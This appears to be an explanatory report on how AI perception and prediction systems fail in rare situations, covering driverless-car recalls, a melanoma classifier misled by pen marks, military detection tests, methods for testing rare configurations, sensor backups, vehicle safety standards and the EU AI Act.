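Even a system that correctly identifies a bus can misjudge how it will move. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise explains the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023):

1. The car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop.
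2. The bus turned so that its rear section completely hid its front section.
3. The bus slowed down, but the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward.
4. It assumed that the rear section would follow the front, so it began to brake too late.

The impact speed was about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise traced the fault to software it had released in January 2023.

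In Tempe, Uber's system discarded useful information about where the woman had been. Cruise's system relied too much on its prediction for a part of the bus it could no longer see, even though the visible part was slowing down. Keeping an object's history therefore helps only if the system can use new evidence to correct its predictions.

Waymo, another operator of driverless cars, recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck in a shared turning lane was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says that its software may wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck.

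A vehicle's orientation is normally a good guide to its motion, since vehicles usually travel in the direction they face and trailers usually swing into line, but this pickup did neither. Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, in a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International. The pickup's unusual pose therefore seems to have led the software to mispredict its motion, not to misidentify it. But the field for the cause is blank in the recall report, and the report doesn't include the path the software predicted.

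The tow truck did not stop after the first collision, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, which is consistent with the two collisions because both involved the same pickup.

They do show how errors can repeat across a fleet. Suppose two human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging the pickup. The chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. Two cars with identical software and the same error rate will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that both misjudge it could be close to 1 in 100. The recall covered all 444 vehicles with the affected software. Sharing software also makes repair quicker, and Waymo updated the whole fleet within about a month of starting.

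Both accounts come from the companies. They are good evidence that the collisions happened and that each company found an error in motion prediction, but they omit the sensor data outsiders would need to check the explanations.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

More recent Waymo recalls also involve errors after recognition. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, submitted to NHTSA in December 2025, the company reports that some cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The cars had probably detected the bus, since they began to respond correctly. The failure was most likely in planning, although a car could also have lost track of the lights or the arm.

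NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a July 2026 recall of Waymo cars that may enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo says the cars may give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a planning error and the second is a perception error, so better recognition would fix only some of these cases.

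### Pen marks beside skin lesions

In medicine, an object's surroundings can change a model's diagnosis. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so pen marks may be more common beside melanomas than beside harmless moles in training photographs. A model trained on these photographs can then base its diagnosis on the pen marks rather than the mole.

In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University tested this with a commercial image classifier for melanoma. They used pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, without pen marks, with pen marks, and cropped to reduce the background.

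| Pictures | Harmless moles labelled as melanoma | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|
| Without pen marks | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| With pen marks | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Cropped | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

Pen marks more than tripled the number of false alarms. This is much better evidence of a context error than any of the crashes, because the researchers could compare the same lesions with and without the marks. The study included only 23 melanomas, however, so it provides little evidence about whether pen marks help the classifier detect more of them.

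The classifier could still usually tell melanomas from harmless moles when all of them had pen marks. The chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless mole fell only from 96.9% to 92.2%. But the marks raised the scores of harmless moles, pushing many above the fixed threshold for melanoma. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these false alarms, but in a clinic where only some lesions have pen marks, it could cause the classifier to miss unmarked melanomas.

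The study measured classification errors, not harm to patients. If doctors relied on the incorrect labels, the most direct risk would be unnecessary surgery. Photographing a mole before drawing on the skin avoids these errors.

### Marines and missiles

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to reach a person-detection system without being detected. Engineers had trained the system on Marines walking around, and it detected none of the eight. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself with parts of a fir tree.

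Both tricks kept the system from detecting a person. Somersaulting puts the person in an unusual pose, while a box hides them almost completely. A human observer would probably notice a box moving across open ground, even without seeing who was inside, but a system that looks only for people may not report it. The story is an anecdote Scharre heard from a DARPA official, so it can't be used to estimate how often such tricks work.

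Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes a US Air Force test of an experimental targeting program. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program first received data from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. He said its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent" when it received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

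The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the test doesn't show how much of the failure the angle caused. Simpson gave no exact accuracy for the original conditions, and the article doesn't report how many images the test used or how it defined a correct answer. The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence in the new conditions, not its earlier accuracy.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that programs become brittle when they learn from too many images of one type or from one viewpoint. Collecting images from more angles is harder for missiles than for pedestrians, because the military may have many overhead images of a foreign missile but few others. Developers have therefore turned to synthetic images, as researchers did in the pose experiments.

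Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence than its accuracy. He said it was confident it was right 90% of the time. If this means that its average confidence was 90%, it should have been right about 90% of the time, but it was right only about 25% of the time. In that case, accepting only answers with confidence above, say, 80% would have let through many of the wrong ones.

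## Testing safety-critical systems for rare configurations

Suppose one street picture in 1,000 shows an overturned vehicle. A detector that misses every overturned vehicle but makes no other mistakes still handles 99.9% of the pictures correctly. A detector that also finds the overturned vehicles scores 100%, and a buyer comparing the two could easily overlook the difference.

If $p_c$ is the share of situations of kind $c$ and $f_c$ is the failure rate in those situations, the overall failure rate is

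$$F=\sum_c p_c f_c$$

A rare situation has a tiny $p_c$, so even a 100% failure rate there hardly changes the overall rate $F$. Measuring $f_c$ for overturned vehicles requires pictures of overturned vehicles. Thomas O'Shea-Wheller, who studies wildlife recognition at the University of Exeter, makes a similar point in GeekWeek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, a Polish report on a 2026 article in *PLOS Biology*. He says the only reliable way to judge how well a model will work is to test it in the specific situations where people will use it.

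### Covering every pair of values

Suppose a tester describes street scenes by ten factors: the kind of vehicle, its colour, roll, pitch and distance, the time of day, the weather, the type of road, the background, and how much of the vehicle is hidden. If each factor has five possible values, there are $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take more than 18 years.

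In combinatorial testing, the tester picks a small number $t$ and ensures that every combination of values of any $t$ factors appears in at least one test. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) proposes this for neural-network object detectors, because these detectors may be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties.

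With $t=2$, the ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed.

For ten factors, 25 tests are slightly too few. Every pair of values from different factors would have to appear exactly once, so no two tests could agree on more than one factor. Each value would appear in five tests, so any given test would share each of its ten values with four others. Those would have to be 40 different tests, but only 24 remain. The minimum is a few dozen, still a tiny fraction of the ten million possible configurations.

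*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a set. *ComOpT* (2021), a program that generates driving scenarios, leaves out impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road, and chooses each new scenario to raise coverage as much as possible. A tester who also leaves out combinations that are unlikely but possible, such as a bus on its side, will remove the rare configurations that the tests need to include.

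A test set that covers every pair of factor values can still miss most three-way combinations. Ten factors have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 40 tests can contain at most 4,800 of them. If a detector fails only on white trucks lying on their sides at dawn, a 40-test set that covers all pairs will probably miss the problem. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* cites studies in which testing two-way to four-way combinations could find over 90% of software failures, but it recommends adding random tests.

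The need to divide continuous factors into ranges also makes testing difficult. Five equal ranges of roll are each 72° wide, but in the pose experiments a roll of about 9° could cause an error. A combination of settings that triggers a bug in ordinary software will often do so every time, but testing a neural network on one picture of a bus at 90° reveals little about how it will classify the same bus at 110°, even if both angles are in the same range.

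### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Repeated trials can put a limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

In general, the limit is about $3/n$. The trials must be independent, so 3,000 video frames of one overturned truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Engineers who fix a failure and then repeat the same tests can't use the formula, because they have designed the system with those tests in mind.

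The limit applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. If one street scene in 100,000 contains an overturned vehicle, 3,000 random scenes have a 97% chance of containing none, so a detector that misses every overturned vehicle would usually pass. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% on overturned vehicles requires 3,000 scenes that contain one, and finding that many by random driving would take about 300 million scenes.

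Test coverage therefore doesn't measure the failure rate. Forty tests can cover every pair of values, but even 40 random trials without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate.

### Simulated and generated scenes

Simulation lets a tester place the same truck on the same road in the same light, first upright and then on its side, so any difference in the results is due to the pose.

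The geometry of a simulated scene should transfer well to real cameras, since an accurate 3D model of a truck shows the same surfaces as the real truck from the same position. Glare, dirt on the lens, wet roads and camera noise are harder to reproduce. Lidar and radar signals are also harder to reproduce because they depend on the materials they hit.

Earlier experiments give only indirect evidence about the size of this gap. Abbas and Deny found that accuracy dropped much less on videos of real objects than on rotated renderings, but the videos didn't include upside-down views, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

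A more direct check would be to lay a real truck on its side on a test track, simulate the same scene, and compare the results pose by pose. Average scores may match even when the simulation predicts the wrong failures, for example if the detector fails at 90° in simulation but at 120° on the track. Without this check, a failure in simulation is a reason to test the real system, and a pass is weak evidence of safety.

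Simulation is probably more reliable for motion prediction, which can use recorded positions and labels instead of images. A developer could replay the movement of the backwards-towed pickup truck from the Waymo recall without generating realistic camera images of it.

The worst scenes may also depend on the system. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a method of searching for inputs that make a particular system highly uncertain about its surroundings. This method could miss errors the system makes with high confidence. Searching for poses that produce a wrong label, as in the renderer experiments, can find those errors too.

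Image generators can make scenes that look more like photographs than rendered scenes do. But they may change the object too, as LANCE did when it was supposed to edit only the setting. A generator trained mostly on images of upright buses might draw an overturned bus with an impossible underside, and a detector's failure to recognise the bus would then be hard to interpret.

*WM-Cov* (2026) addresses this problem for learned driving simulators, which are networks that generate the scene as the simulated car moves through it. It sorts each run by location, interaction between road users, risk, behaviour, outcome and validity, meaning whether the result is acceptable as test evidence. It then combines coverage of individual categories with coverage of pairs:

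$$\mathrm{Cov}=\alpha\sum_d w_d\,\mathrm{Cov}_d+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_d$ is the share of the possible values of dimension $d$ that the tests reached, $w_d$ is that dimension's weight, and $\alpha$ balances the two kinds of coverage. If the tests reach every individual value but only 40% of the pairs, the combined coverage with $\alpha$ at 0.5 is 70%, so testers should also check the pair score separately. None of these numbers measures how closely the generated images match those from a real camera.

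### Real corner cases and monitoring

Testing on photographs of rare road scenes avoids the gap between simulation and reality. *CODA* (2022) is a dataset of 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved a mean average recall (recall averaged over several thresholds for box overlap) of at most 12.8% on it. A detector designed to find unfamiliar objects was also unreliable.

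These results are from 2022. Newer detectors that accept any object name may find more of the objects, but the one in the ORIC tests also reported many objects that weren't there.

The detectors' low scores on CODA don't isolate the effects of pose or context either. Many of the dataset's objects are unusual on a road because of what they are, such as a dog crossing a street, and the detectors were trained to recognize a fixed list of common road users. The dataset also has no matching pictures of the same objects in ordinary settings.

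CODA is also too small to establish a low failure rate. It contains about 6,000 unusual objects, or at most 200 per category on average. Even if a detector found all 200 in a category, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1.5%. That limit might not apply to another camera or country, since the camera-trap experiments showed that error rates can double at new locations.

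Monitoring after deployment uses the vehicle's real sensors in real conditions and can find situations that no tester thought of. A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres a week will meet a once-in-100-million-kilometres situation about every ten weeks. However, this approach exposes the public to any failure that occurs.

Monitoring is also likely to miss some failures, because an undetected object doesn't itself trigger a recording. Developers can find some of these failures by looking for sudden braking, driver interventions, or objects that lidar detected and the camera didn't. If every sensor misses an object and no incident follows, developers may never discover the error.

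### Backups for a recognition error

A car can avoid an overturned truck without classifying it as a truck. Several backups can make up for a missing or wrong label, but each can fail for the same reason as the camera.

| Backup | How it helps | When it shares the camera's weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar or radar | Measures distance without relying on colour or texture | Its software learned from the same ordinary scenes, or it can't trigger braking without the camera |
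| Tracking over time | Fills in an object missed in a few frames | The object looks unfamiliar in every frame |
| Treating any solid object as an obstacle | Works without a label | The system uses the same camera images to decide what is solid |
| Handing over to a person | People recognise unusual poses well if they have time | The system doesn't notice its error, or the person gets only a brief look |

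The value of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the results. Suppose a camera and a lidar each detect 90% of obstacles, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle brakes for 99% of them, while a car that brakes only when both do brakes for 81%. The Tesla in the Delray Beach crash required its camera and radar to agree.

Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a nonexistent obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, a car that brakes when either sensor reports one will brake unnecessarily in about 2% of those scenes, while a car that requires both will do so in 0.01%.

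Two sensors' errors are less likely to be independent in unusual scenes. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of ordinary obstacles and 50% of overturned trucks, and one obstacle in 1,000 is an overturned truck. Even if the sensors' misses are independent within each group, about 0.035% of all obstacles are missed by both. Multiplying the sensors' average miss rates would give only 0.011%. About seven in ten of the obstacles missed by both are overturned trucks.

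Attacks also show that sensors can fail together. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists simulated attacks on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, including false points added to lidar data and images designed to fool a system that combines several sensors. These attacks don't show how often such failures happen without an attacker.

Tracking helps most with brief errors. If a detector independently misses an object in 10% of frames, it will miss the object in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times. But if the object's pose causes the error, five frames may be little better than one. Tracking also depends on keeping a record of an object's earlier positions, which Uber's system failed to do in Tempe.

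Treating every solid object as an obstacle would help a self-driving car avoid an elephant or an overturned truck, but the car still has to predict how an object will move.

Handing control to a person takes time, and at 110 km/h a car travels about 92 metres in three seconds. A driver who looks up at the last moment may also have trouble recognising an overturned truck, just as people had trouble recognising rotated objects they saw only briefly.

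### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

A camera and its software can work as designed and still miss an overturned truck. The older vehicle safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken component or a software bug. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise without a fault. Its examples include a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly, and it says such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

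The standard applies to driving automation from level 1, which assists a driver, to level 5, which needs none. ISO sets out a process that includes the following steps:

1. Identify weaknesses in the system and the conditions that could trigger them.
2. Decide whether the system's response is acceptable.
3. If necessary, change the system, restrict where it can operate, or hand control to someone else.
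4. Test known hazardous scenarios and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones.
5. Keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

An overturned truck could be a triggering condition under ISO 21448, but developers determine which conditions to test through their own analysis. The standard's annexes are only informative, so any examples in them are guidance rather than requirements. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* notes that the standard's 2019 forerunner suggests combinatorial testing.

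ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI in vehicles. It covers training data, simulated and physical testing, and data collection after deployment. It also states that detailed requirements aren't possible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Developers instead have to make a project-specific argument that the AI is safe enough. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

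UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, takes a similar approach. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists many hazards to consider but doesn't prescribe a fixed set of road tests or a pass mark.

These standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. An assessor who follows them can ask why a developer didn't test overturned vehicles, but none of the standards sets a general minimum number of such tests.

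### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It doesn't specify a level or mention unusual poses or backgrounds. The European Commission's summary of the article says the systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A truck that overturns by accident would fall under robustness because it is not an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

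The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

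Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act lists vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I and only a few of its articles apply to products in that section. Two of those articles affect future vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Article 109* text requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain vehicle safety rules that cover AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* page gives a matching clause for the law on vehicle approval. These clauses have applied since 27 July 2026, but they don't require the Commission to copy Article 15 or to include tests with overturned vehicles.

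The Omnibus also lets EU countries allow road tests of AI products in Section B, to check whether they meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The developer and the authority must agree on a test plan, but the law doesn't require the plan to include rare scenes.

The Act applies more directly to medical devices, which are in Section A. A high-risk skin-cancer classifier will have to comply with Article 15 from August 2028, although the Commission may limit some requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection. A classifier already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly or it is intended for use by public authorities. Article 15 doesn't specifically require testing a classifier on images with pen marks. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.
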